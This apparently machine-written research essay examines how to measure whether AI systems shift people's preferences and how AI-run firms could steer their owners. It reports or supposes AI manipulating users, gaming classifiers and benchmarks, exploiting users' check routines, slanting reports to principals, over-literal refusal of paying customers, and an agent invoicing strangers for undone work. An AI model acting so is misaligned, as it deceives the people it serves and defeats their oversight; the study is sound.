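Even when the options are the same, different ways of measuring preferences can give different results. In *PRISM-X*, participants both ranked and rated four models after the same conversations, and their highest-ranked model was also their highest-rated one 68.8% of the time. The most they would pay for each model usually agreed with their ratings. But the model they spoke to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated favorite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Part of an apparent preference shift could therefore come from a change of method, for instance if a platform surveyed people in January and inferred their preferences from clicks in March.

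Kirk and colleagues also asked participants how acceptable they found various ways for an AI to learn their preferences. Methods that relied on explicit answers or ratings averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that inferred preferences from sources such as chat history or personality averaged 52. Asking people directly may therefore be the most acceptable way to record an initial baseline, as well as the simplest.

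An assistant could learn Alice's initial preferences by interviewing her when she first signs up, but the interview itself could influence her answers. Shen and colleagues found that an assistant with a harmful hidden aim could shift people's views by about 10 points in a conversation no longer than such an interview. If developers reward an assistant for satisfying the preferences it records, they also reward it for steering Alice towards answers that will be easy to satisfy. Her initial baseline would then include the assistant's influence. A fixed questionnaire that she answers before the assistant has said anything would avoid this problem, although its wording would still affect her answers.

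## What could serve as a better baseline?

A controlled trial can estimate how far an AI moved people's preferences from what they would otherwise have been, but a large change can be a good one. If Alice learns that a lab misread her blood test, she may quickly change her mind about fast food, with good reason. Researchers have therefore proposed standards that allow some kinds of influence and rule out others. Most of these standards permit changes that an initial-preference baseline would count against the AI, but an AI could pass any of them without deserving to.

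### Capping the amount of influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose limiting how much an AI may change what someone wants. Let $\theta_t$ stand for Alice's preferences at step $t$, $\pi$ for the AI's policy and $\pi_0$ for a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. The gap between the two at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

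where $d$ measures distance and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the ways things might turn out. The AI has to satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_{t} \Delta_t \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for every } t$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Alice's interest in politics would stay at 2 on a ten-point scale without the AI. The developer sets the total budget $B$ at 6 and the limit $\delta_{\max}$ at 2. Three AIs would fare as follows over four weeks:

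| Effect on Alice | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Sum of gaps | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Sudden, then fading | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.5 | Yes |
| Sudden and lasting | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | No |

Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit how fast preferences shift, but the formula limits how far Alice's preferences are from the baseline at each moment. An AI can therefore shift her preferences by the full $\delta_{\max}$ in the first week, as the second AI does. A limit on speed would cap how much that distance can grow from one week to the next.

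A lasting change uses up some of the budget every week, so an AI that raised Alice's interest by half a point and left it there would exceed the budget in week 13. To stay within it, the AI would have to push her back towards 2, even if she was glad of the change. The agent that rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt had the same fault. A developer could avoid this by letting the budget grow with time.

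Comparing averages also hides some large changes. Suppose an AI is equally likely to raise Alice's support for a policy from 5 to 9 or to lower it from 5 to 1. Her average support is still 5, so the gap is zero, although her support shifts by 4 points either way.

A developer could fix all of these faults by changing the formulas, but a cap on the size of preference changes would still treat good and bad changes alike. An AI limited to a fixed amount of influence will use it where it increases its reward most, so a recommender rewarded for clicks will shift users toward the tastes that bring the most clicks. The cap does limit the damage, so it is useful when nobody can tell which changes are good.

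Kanwal and Tran admit that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. If a gambler's habit would have continued without the AI, an assistant that reduces his interest in gambling uses up its budget just as one that increases it would. They say that preserving someone's agency may require intervention in such cases. Someone then has to decide which preferences justify intervention, because the cap does not distinguish between them.

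Kanwal and Tran would apply the cap together with other constraints. One forbids the AI from increasing, on average, the factual errors behind a person's preferences. This would rule out an AI that converted Bob with false claims about the moon landing, but not one that changed what he cared about without misinforming him, because the constraint covers only matters of fact.

### Letting the later self judge

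Another of their constraints, reflective endorsement, asks the person to judge the whole course of events at the end. With $\tau$ for what happened and $\theta_T$ for the person's final preferences, the condition is

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\, \theta_T) \le \varepsilon$$

where $D_{\text{refl}}$ is high if the person would now prefer some readily available alternative to what happened, and $\varepsilon$ is the amount of regret the developer will tolerate.

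This test handles several cases where the baselines failed. It lets the trainer nudge Diana when she is tired, because she is glad of it once she feels energized. It also protects Derek, who hates being a poet and wishes the assistant had left him alone.

A manipulative AI can fully satisfy this condition, as it does in Bob's case. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he much prefers what happened to being left alone, and he regrets nothing. Carroll and colleagues say that maximizing a person's final ratings gives an AI "carte blanche" for influence, because the person's earlier views are ignored.

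Reflective endorsement is a constraint rather than a goal, so by itself it doesn't reward an AI for converting Bob. But if the AI gains from converting him for some other reason, such as clicks, the constraint gives it a reason to convince him completely. The AI passes the test if Bob is fully convinced, but fails if he is only half convinced and later regrets the change. The test for distorted values that Sharma and colleagues used has a similar gap.

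The timing of the judgement matters too. Kanwal and Tran mention that a developer could require endorsement over a period instead of on a single date. A developer could also have people spend time away from the AI before judging it. That would work for Bob, who returns to his natural state one step after the content stops and would then condemn the whole thing, but it wouldn't work for someone whose preferences had changed permanently.

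### Asking people which changes they want

The numbers for Bob and Diana were identical, so no rule based on them could both protect him and help her. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of preference that could be used to distinguish the two cases. Meta-preferences are preferences about what to prefer, and preference-change preferences are about how one's preferences come to change. Someone may wish she enjoyed exercise and welcome a trainer's encouragement, but object to an app that gets her to the gym by making her ashamed of her body.

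Suppose tired Diana would like to be an energetic person, so she adds 150 points to her earlier ratings for each step that leaves her energized. By her initial preferences, a nudge then scores −100 + 150 = 50 points, while leaving her on the couch scores 10. Natural Bob has no wish to be a conspiracy theorist, so he adds nothing for becoming one. An initial baseline that included these ratings would favor nudging Diana and leaving Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues say that their model can express such wishes only indirectly, and they suggest letting reward functions score the change from one reward function to another.

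Ashton and Franklin consider how a recommender might use this information. If it could predict how an item would change a user, it could get her permission before showing the item, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred. If it has inferred from a few evenings that she loves 1970s musicals, she could mark those evenings as an anomaly.

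To ask a user's permission, a platform would need the forecasts of preference change that proved hard to make, and each item's effect may be tiny. Few people would read a consent request before every video. The platform could instead ask once for permission to broaden the user's interests, but that request would be so vague that it could cover almost any change.

Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a more basic problem. A recommender could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change her other preferences with her full approval. They don't know how easy this would be, but they cite work suggesting that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. For instance, walking past a fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness can change even that wish. Alice's meta-preferences may have changed too. When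 she told her assistant to refuse her later requests, she was saying which of her preferences should take priority. An assistant that soothed her until she no longer minded which one did would have removed the meta-preference that was meant to protect her.

A developer could prevent this by recording Alice's meta-preferences at the start and never updating them, but that would be another initial baseline, with the same risk of lock-in. A person can have good reason to change her mind about who she wants to be. Franklin and colleagues also warn against letting a weak meta-preference automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone who vaguely feels he ought to like opera may not want an assistant to make him like it.

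Some philosophers and economists would use as the baseline what a person would want if she had full information, enough time and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues reply that choosing those conditions already depends on the person's meta-preferences, because some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than in calm reflection.

### Judging how the change came about

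*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that people can change their values in legitimate and illegitimate ways, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor hinder legitimate ones. On this view, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it happened. Alice's new taste for fast food might be legitimate if she read the medical evidence and became less worried, but illegitimate if her assistant lied to her.

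This requires a criterion for a legitimate process, and an obvious one is how far the person directed the change herself and whether she could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. If Alice takes an evening class because she suspects she might enjoy cooking, the change easily passes on both counts. If a feed shows her recipes until she loves cooking, the answer is less clear. Nobody lied to her and she could have closed the app, but she never set out to change, and the company chose the recipes for its own reasons.

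Franklin and colleagues discuss other criteria. The philosopher Ben Colburn objects to subliminal methods because people can't understand why they have the resulting preferences. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. Any of these criteria would rule out an AI that deceived Bob, however happy he is afterwards, but would allow an honest tutor to change a pupil a great deal.

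These criteria can conflict, however. Alice freely chose to have her assistant refuse her later requests, which took away some of her ability to change course. Following her original instruction holds her to a plan she may have outgrown, but granting the later requests overrides a choice that was entirely her own.

An AI could also learn to imitate a good process. For example, a recommender can offer a prominent "stop" button to people who no longer want to press it. Sharma and colleagues used a classifier whose output depends partly on whether users say they decided for themselves. A developer who trained an assistant to score well on it might well produce one that steers users into stating its conclusion themselves, as good salespeople do. The classifier is safer for auditing conversations not used in training.

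### The test in European law

The European Union's AI Act combines a test of process with a counterfactual one. The 2021 draft of Article 5, quoted by Franklin and colleagues, prohibited subliminal techniques that materially distorted a person's behaviour and caused physical or psychological harm. It would not have covered a chatbot that manipulated people openly, which Ashton and Franklin consider possible because someone can know exactly how a technique works and still fall for it.

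The enacted article also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. In outline, it prohibits a system that uses them if they appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This applies whether distorting people's behaviour is the system's objective or only its effect, so a regulator doesn't have to show that the AI had an incentive to change anyone.

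The counterfactual part resembles the natural baseline, but it is easier to test because it concerns decisions instead of preferences. Suppose 30% of people who use an honest assistant buy an expensive insurance policy, and 42% of similar people who use a deceptive one do. The deception then changed the decisions of at least 12 people in every 100. Applying the natural baseline would require knowing what each of the 100 would have come to want.

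The article permits honest persuasion, however far it moves people, so it allows much that an initial baseline would penalize. Gradual changes are harder to judge. If an assistant soothes Alice's worries in January, by March she orders the burger because she wants it. One burger does her little harm, so a regulator would have to show that the soothing was manipulative and trace a year of meals back to it. An AI that spread its influence over many small decisions would be hard to catch, even if the law clearly applied to it.

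### Comparing the AI with a good discussion

Another approach is to find a process that most people already trust, measure how it changes opinions and check whether an AI changes them in the same direction. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as that process. The organizers of a deliberative poll ask a random sample of citizens for their views on various proposals. The citizens then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the proposals in small groups with people who may disagree, and question competing experts before giving their views again.

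The benchmark uses the results of four large American polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants. The polls covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. The researchers then recruited 4,088 other Americans and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six models from 2025: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of them discussed their topic with the model, for about ten minutes on average. The rest talked to it about travel, so that the researchers could separate the effect of discussing the topic from the effect of using a chatbot.

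On a scale from 0 to 10, people who discussed their topic moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 points on the chatbot questions. These figures count movement in either direction and include the ordinary variation in people's answers, but the shifts were significantly larger than in the travel group. Averaged over participants, the shifts on the 65 proposals tended to go the same way as in the polls, and the association was statistically significant for both the political questions (p = 0.02) and the chatbot questions (p = 0.01).

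Hewitt and colleagues found no such association in the travel group and conclude that discussing the topic caused the association in the other group. They are probably right, though the travel group was only a third the size of the other, so a weak association would have been harder to detect. The six models had very similar effects, even though participants found some much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

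The averages don't show whether people's opinions moved closer together. In the polls, the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points, but after the AI conversations it was practically unchanged (+0.03). The overall spread of opinions also narrowed in the polls. It widened by about 0.1 points after the AI conversations, although the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but didn't test this.

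Using the polls as a baseline means comparing people's views with roughly what they would think after a fair discussion, instead of with what they thought before. This permits large changes of mind and doesn't reward an AI for resisting them.

Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt say in *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* that developers shouldn't train models to score well on the benchmark. It checks where people end up, so a model can move them in the "right" direction with bad arguments or by presenting only one side. Training on the score would teach a model to push people towards the results of past polls by whatever means worked. The researchers would treat a zero or negative correlation as a warning sign, but they don't regard a perfect one as ideal, because an AI might inform people better than the poll did and lead them to a different conclusion. They recommend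 combining the benchmark with tests of whether a model leaves people with true beliefs and presents different viewpoints fairly.

Running the benchmark also requires new polls regularly. The researchers left out immigration, among other issues, because the relevant facts had changed since the last poll, and they expect many of the remaining questions to go out of date soon. They plan to check each new model with simulated users and recruit real people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. A poll also measures a population's average view on a public question, so it can't show what Alice would conclude about her diet, and nobody is likely to hold a deliberative poll on that.

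### Letting users limit their own drift

So far, a developer or regulator has applied each standard. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, consider what users can do for themselves. In their model, an opinion is a number $x$ between −1 and 1, and the platform recommends an item with position $u$. If the user clicks, her next opinion is a mixture of the opinion she started with, her latest opinion and the item:

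$$x_k = \alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1} + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u_{k-1}$$

If she doesn't click, the item drops out and her opinion drifts back towards $x_0$:

$$x_k = \frac{\alpha x_0 + \beta x_{k-1}}{\alpha+\beta}$$

A user might start out firmly against some policy, at −1, while the platform keeps recommending articles in favour of it, at +1. With the values from the paper's simulations, $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.2$, one article moves her to 0.1. If she clicks every time, she ends up at 0.375, mildly in favour.

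She can instead divide her time into blocks of eight recommendations, click on the first few in each block and ignore the rest. If her opinion at the end of a block is at least 0.1 from where it started, she clicks on three fewer in the next block. In this example, she goes from eight clicks to five and then to two. She stays at two because the six recommendations she ignores bring her opinion almost back to −1.

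Mollabagher and Naghizadeh score the user by what she gets from the content, minus a penalty for how far her opinion has moved. If each click is worth one point and she weighs enjoyment and stability equally, always clicking scores about −0.19 in the long run, and giving up the platform scores 0. Following the rule scores about 0.12, so she does best by using the platform in moderation. For a user who cares much more about the content than about drifting, the rule can do no better than always clicking.

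The rule compares the user with her own starting point, as an initial baseline does, but she sets the tolerance and can raise it if she decides the change is good. No AI has to know her preferences or agree to protect them, but she has to notice her own drift. That is difficult when people's answers vary from day to day, and someone in influenced Bob's position may not want to check. In the model, opinions also return to where they started once people stop clicking, but a belief built up over a year of watching videos may not.

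Even when the rule works, it controls her opinion only at the moment she checks. In the example, her opinion swings to about 0.32 in the middle of every block before it returns to −1. If an election fell at that point, she would vote for the policy. A platform that had learned her routine could exploit this by recommending its most persuasive articles just after each check and harmless ones just before the next. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh leave the study of platforms that respond to users' drift to future research.

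## Can preference shifts be measured in the people who direct an AI-run organization?

In an AI-run organization, AI systems do most of the work and make most of the decisions under human principals, the people whose wishes the organization should carry out. There may be only a few principals to study, whereas a video platform can study millions of users. Three owners, for example, might direct a firm for a decade and learn nearly everything they know about it from the AI systems that run it. No published study seems to have measured whether AI changes what such people want, so most of what can be said about them is inferred from research on other people and from the small businesses that AI agents have run so far.

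### How far AI runs organizations in late 2026

On 30 November 2026, three leading AI models launched five real businesses each in a test by the start-up Andon Labs. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a way to take payments and 77 hours. All 15 lost money, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742 in total, before the cost of running the models. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the sales but spent heavily on advertising. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by losing the least, though it sold nothing and turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery times too literally.

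Many businesses founded by people also lose money in their first three days, so we can't conclude much from the losses alone. The test is better evidence of how much help the models needed. According to Faisal, the rules allowed no human help, but Astra asked for it 21 times. Faisal also writes that Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks the other two models passed to a human, so people evidently did some of the work.

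An earlier test went worse. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), each model got $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours none had earned anything, and one had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it never did. (The company voided the invoices.)

AI agents have managed shops for longer, with people doing the physical work. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café where an agent hired the staff and ordered the stock while baristas served the customers. In about a month, the café took in $5,700 and spent over $16,000, partly on setup. The agent also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, apparently because it had forgotten its previous orders. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop where an AI manager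 dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The manager had forgotten the policy it wrote, and someone had to remind it.

Models seem to do better in simulation than with real customers and suppliers. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, which simulates a year of running a vending business, the best model finished with an average of about $15,500.

The abilities behind these results are improving quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long those tasks take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that length doubled every four months in the original data, which would make it eight times as long in a year. The November 2026 update added much longer tasks and found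 that some abilities were still growing exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed earlier data from the same evaluator, METR, and found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a model rated at ten hours might really manage anything from about 4 to 23 hours.

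Running an organization also takes judgement, which is harder to check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Work inside companies is also messier than benchmark tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

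AI agents can do much of the work of running a small business for days or months, while people set the rules, correct mistakes and deal with whatever the agents can't. None of these businesses has run for years under a few principals who leave the decisions to the agents. A study of such principals would have few people to recruit today, but AI abilities are growing fast enough that this could change within a few years.

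### How an organization could change what its principals want

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of economies, cultures and states without a sudden takeover by AI. Two steps of their argument apply to principals. First, firms that insist on close human oversight will fall behind firms that hand decisions to AI, so competition pushes owners to make fewer decisions themselves. Second, as people rely on AI for news and analysis, most of what they know about the world comes to them through AI systems.

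The paper is about whole societies, so applying it to three owners is an inference. The inference seems fairly safe, because an owner of an AI-run firm would already learn about the firm mostly through AI.

In a hypothetical firm, the owners decide every year how much to borrow. The AI's monthly report might open with the orders the firm missed for lack of money and leave the interest payments to an appendix. It might offer three plans, with borrowed money covering 40%, 55% or 70% of the firm's assets, and a year later three more at 50%, 65% and 80%. An owner who always picks the middle plan would move from 55% to 65% without changing her mind, though after a few years at 65% she may come to think of it as normal. A forecast of steady profits would make heavy borrowing look safe. Two good years on borrowed money may do as much as any report to make the owners like borrowing.

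Human managers do these things too, but the owner of an ordinary firm can talk to a warehouse manager who thinks the finance director is wrong. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions have served people tolerably well partly because they needed human labour and thought. When a single model writes the reports, plans and forecasts, a slant in one is likely to appear in the others, and the owner may have no human employees to ask for another view.

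The AI could shift its owners' preferences without trying to. If its training rewards it for getting plans approved, it has the same kind of incentive as a recommender, because owners who tolerate more debt reject fewer plans. If it is rewarded only for profit, persuading the owners may still be the quickest way to a profitable loan. The false invoices in Bottleneck Labs' test show that an agent told to make money may mislead strangers, but not that it would mislead the people who direct it.

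No one knows how large the effect would be. If one conversation with an assistant that has a hidden aim can shift people's opinions, five years of reports might shift them much more. But the owners might also get used to the reports and discount them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes only feedback that makes matters worse, and a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have argued over new technologies, organized against them and changed their course. Similar resistance could arise in a firm, where co-owners quarrel and banks refuse loans. An owner who suspects that the AI is steering her may also do the opposite out of irritation, a response psychologists call reactance.

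This is a good reason to doubt that the drift is inevitable, but it is weaker for three owners who all read the same report than for a society with a free press and an opposition. Resistance also makes a shift harder to see. If the bank won't let the firm's debt go above 50%, the accounts will show 50% even when the owners have come to want 60%. Measuring the shift therefore requires finding out what the owners want.

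### Which assumptions of the recommender methods survive

The 2022 method for estimating a recommender's effect on its users has not been tried on principals, so its assumptions are the only basis for judging how well it could work for them.

Estimating preference shifts this way requires data from many similar users, so it fails for a firm with three owners. Carroll and colleagues (2022) tested the method on thousands of simulated users whose preferences all changed by the same rule. They expect that real users would require much more data, and more varied data, because people's beliefs about the world also affect how their preferences change. Pooling data from the owners of many firms would help a little, but a bakery and a shipping company face different decisions, and nobody has records from thousands of AI-run firms.

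The default course without the AI also fails as a baseline. If the AI in an AI-run firm did nothing, the firm would stop paying its suppliers and collapse within weeks, so the owners' "natural" preferences would be those of people whose business had just failed. Picking plans at random, the equivalent of a random feed, would ruin the firm almost as fast. A similar firm under human managers is a more sensible default, but those managers influence owners too, so the comparison is between two sets of influences. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about competition, such firms will also become rarer and less typical, since the owners who hold out against AI may have been more cautious from the start.

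Simulated histories in the experiment were ten steps long, but owners who make one decision a week for five years make 260. If a simulation underestimates the weekly drift in acceptable debt by a tenth of a percentage point, it is wrong by one point after ten steps, which hardly matters, but by 26 points after 260. Carroll and colleagues also say that what they call preferences describe behaviour at a given moment and are poorly suited to capturing long-term preferences, which would include an owner's hopes for her firm in twenty years' time. So the method can't forecast a five-year shift. This matters less for measuring a shift that has already happened, because someone can ask the owners again every year.

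The assumed choice model is much less reliable here because it treats each choice as a sign of what the person values, but busy principals approve many things without reading them. Suppose a director reads one proposal in five, approves half of those, and approves the rest unread, so that she approves 90% overall. Under the logit formula with $\beta$ set to 1, approving a proposal would appear to be worth 2.2 points more to her than rejecting it, although she is evenly split on the ones she reads. If her workload doubles and she reads only one in ten, the approval rate rises to 95% and the inferred value to 2.9. Her preferences would seem to have shifted when she had only become busier. Principals also bargain with each other and vote tactically, so even their considered choices may not reflect what they value. The best fix is probably to ask principals about their preferences instead of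 inferring them from approvals.

Another problem is who keeps the records. Ordinary software logs what a recommender showed and what the user clicked, and the recommender can't edit the log. In an AI-run firm, AI systems may write the minutes, summarize the discussion and decide which rejected plans to record. Even if they don't try to deceive anyone, their mistakes can spoil the record, as the forgotten orders in Stockholm and the forgotten policy in San Francisco suggest. An outside party could store copies that the AI can't alter, which would prevent later editing but not a selective first draft. The principals would therefore have to write down their own wishes, or have a person do it.

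The assumption that there is one person with one set of preferences is the easiest to fix. Suppose three owners would accept debt ratios of 20%, 30% and 40%. If the most cautious one sells her share to someone who would accept 50%, the average rises from 30% to 40% although nobody has changed their mind. Recording each owner separately and comparing people only with their earlier selves avoids this error, but it doesn't settle how to weigh owners who disagree. Carroll and colleagues (2024) see a similarity between combining one person's preferences over time and combining those of different people, with the added complication that an AI can change them. A firm with three owners has to combine preferences both over time and across people.

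### Three owners and their debts

Even a careful measurement might establish little, as an invented example shows. In 2027, before AI takes over the running of their firm, three owners say what share of its assets they would be willing to finance with borrowed money. Their average answer is 30%, and by 2032 it has risen to 60%. Over the same period, the average among owners of comparable firms rises from 30% to 45%, perhaps because interest rates fell.

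The owners have shifted by 60 − 30 = 30 points from the initial baseline. They have shifted by 60 − 45 = 15 points from the natural baseline, which uses the comparison owners to estimate what would have happened anyway. The other 15 points are the shift that owners in general went through.

Owners vary, however. Suppose that five-year changes in acceptable debt differ between owners with a standard deviation of 15 points. The standard error, which measures how far an average is likely to stray by chance, is then, for three owners,

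$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 8.7$$

Even if the comparison group were so large that its average was exact, the usual 95% range for the AI's effect would run from about −2 to 32 points. An AI with no effect would produce a gap of at least 15 points, in either direction, about one time in twelve. With only three comparison owners, the standard error would be 12.2 and the range −9 to 39. The 15-point gap is therefore weak evidence that the AI had an effect. The 30-point change from the initial baseline is much too large to be due to chance, but it shows only that the owners changed, not why.

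Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the three owners' changes as independent. The owners attend the same meetings and may be friends. One of them might read a book in praise of borrowing and persuade the other two, with no help from the AI. If shared influences gave their changes a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would rise from 8.7 to 12.2. Having ten owners in the same firm would reduce it only to 11.1. Studying six firms, each with three owners, would reduce it to 5, which is small enough to detect a 15-point gap. So a single firm probably can't tell whether its AI is shifting its owners' preferences, but a group of firms that pooled their records might.

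The comparison also assumed that the other owners did without AI. If they rely on it too, a measured gap can mean very different things:

| What the comparison owners use | Debt ratio without any AI | Comparison owners | The three owners | Gap measured | Shift the AI caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 45% | 60% | 15 points | 15 points |
| AI that favours borrowing | 35% | 45% | 60% | 15 points | 25 points |
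| AI that discourages borrowing | 50% | 45% | 60% | 15 points | 10 points |
| The same AI as the three owners | 35% | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 25 points |

Nobody could observe the second column once every firm used AI. The last row is the most worrying, because a few companies supply most of the leading models. If one model nudged every owner in an industry towards debt, a natural baseline taken from their peers would miss the change, because the peers would have changed too. The initial baseline would still show it, which is a reason to keep that baseline even though it is crude.

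A change in what the owners accept may reflect new beliefs rather than new preferences. Suppose they accepted 30% in 2027 because they thought it carried a 2% chance of bankruptcy within ten years. By 2032 the AI forecasts steadier sales, and the owners think 60% carries the same 2% chance. Their attitude to risk hasn't changed, so the 30-point increase comes entirely from a change of belief. Whether they have learned something or been misled depends on the accuracy of the forecasts, and an accountant can check at least the earlier ones against the sales that followed.

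### Ways to record what principals want

The easiest measure is for principals to write down what they want before the AI starts work, date it, and leave a copy with someone outside the organization. Concrete cases work better than general aims, since "prudent growth" could describe a debt ratio of 30% or 60%. For example, principals could say how much they would borrow to buy a supplier, given its price, the firm's income, and an interest rate of 5%. If they answer the same case differently five years later, a fall in interest rates can't be the reason, because the rate in the case is still 5%. Principals should also give their reasons, so that a later reader can see whether any of them no longer apply.

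People readily agree with their old statements and then edit them, as the PRISM-X participants did, so owners should answer each case again before they see their earlier answers. A person, not the AI, should draft the cases and conduct the interview. Even a good set of cases will become outdated, because owners in 2027 can't foresee what they will have to decide in 2032. In firms that already depend on AI, it is too late to record wishes that AI hasn't influenced. A dated record helps show whether the owners' preferences have changed, but it doesn't settle whether they should be bound by it.

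Asking each owner the same question on several days reduces some of the noise. Suppose an owner's answer to the debt question varies by about 8 points from day to day. With one answer at the start and one at the end, that variation accounts for more than half of the variance behind the 15-point spread. If every owner answered on four separate days at the start and four at the end, the standard error for three owners would fall from 8.7 to about 6.6, and the range for the AI's effect would become roughly 2 to 28 points. This would take a few hours' work. It depends on owners not simply remembering and repeating their answers, so varying the details of the case would help. Repeated asking doesn't reduce the effect of influences that all three owners share.

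Independent briefings could show how much of a shift depends on what the AI has told the owners. An owner might first answer from what she knows, then hear from an adviser who has examined the firm's records without going through its AI, and answer again. If her figure drops from 60% to 50%, about 10 points of the shift depended on information that the adviser disputed or added. The rest could reflect a change in taste or a belief that the adviser shares. Advisers also have opinions, so two who disagree would be better than one. They would also need to do their own analysis, because an adviser who relied on the same model would hardly be independent.

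Access to evidence is the harder problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a useful precedent, although it assessed the speed of research rather than anyone's preferences. METR saw a good deal of internal evidence, but Anthropic could redact anything non-public and removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competing developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they relied on redacted material, but readers had to take much of the rest on trust. Owners have better access than the public because they can order their firm to open its records. But they need to know which records to request, and in an AI-run firm they might have to rely on the AI to tell them.

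Of these measures, only comparison groups address what would have happened without the AI, and they are the hardest to arrange. Few owners would let a researcher decide at random whether AI runs their firm, but they might accept randomizing individual decisions. Suppose the owners face 20 recurring questions on topics such as debt, hiring and prices. For ten chosen at random, they hear from human advisers before they see the AI's report. For the other ten, they get only the AI's report. After two years, someone compares how far the owners' answers have moved on each set.

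This design doesn't need any other firms, and it assigns questions at random. It would probably underestimate the AI's influence, because an owner who learns from an adviser that the AI's sales forecasts are too optimistic will discount them on every question. It also measures only the effect of the AI's reports, so it would miss anything the owners came to want because the firm had made them rich. The firm would have to pay human advisers for half of its main decisions, an expense it would be tempted to cut under pressure from fully automated competitors.

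## Should an AI-run organization follow its directors' earlier wishes or their present ones?

Even good evidence that an AI has changed what its principals want doesn't settle which wishes the organization should carry out. In a hypothetical example, a company's drones find survivors after earthquakes. In 2027 its founder banned military contracts because she didn't want her drones to help anyone kill. AI systems have run the company since then, and the founder died in 2030. In 2033 an army offers $40 million a year for drones to search for wounded soldiers, and four of the five directors want to lift the ban. Two of those four served under the founder and supported the ban at the time. An outside study finds that the AI systems' reports, which emphasized lost sales, caused part of the change.

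Knowing that the reports caused part of the change doesn't tell us whether a director would have favoured lifting the ban without them. Suppose the reports raised each director's support for lifting it by 15 points out of 100. A director now at 80 would have favoured lifting it anyway, but one now at 60 would not.

### What speaks for each

The founder wrote the ban before the AI could influence her. If the ban stands whatever the directors think, the AI gains nothing by persuading them.

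Other people may also have relied on the ban. Kenneth Shepsle (1999), in *The political economy of state reform*, explains that people who are free to go back on a promise often can't make one that others will believe, so they look for ways to bind themselves, as Ulysses did before he heard the Sirens. The ban may have led some engineers to join the drone company and some aid agencies to share data with it. They would have had less reason to do so if any later board could drop the ban for a large enough order.

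On the other hand, the present directors know things the founder could only guess at, such as which army is asking and what the war is about. They also have to answer for the decision, because shareholders can question and dismiss them but not the founder. Shepsle makes a similar point about governments when he criticizes planners who want to shield economic policy from elected politicians. Politicians may be short-sighted, but voters can hold them to account, and a system that bypasses politicians loses legitimacy.

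If the AI's reports are slanted, six years of reading them may have left the directors worse informed than the founder was, so their additional information counts for less.

### Drifting agencies and drifting lawmakers

Lawmakers face a similar problem when they set up a government agency. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, distinguishes two risks. Bureaucratic drift occurs when the agency carries out a different policy from the one the lawmakers wanted. Legislative drift, also called coalitional drift, occurs when later lawmakers with different preferences undo the original bargain. According to Horn (1995), in *The Political Economy of Public Administration*, lawmakers try to protect the agency from their successors while protecting themselves from the agency.

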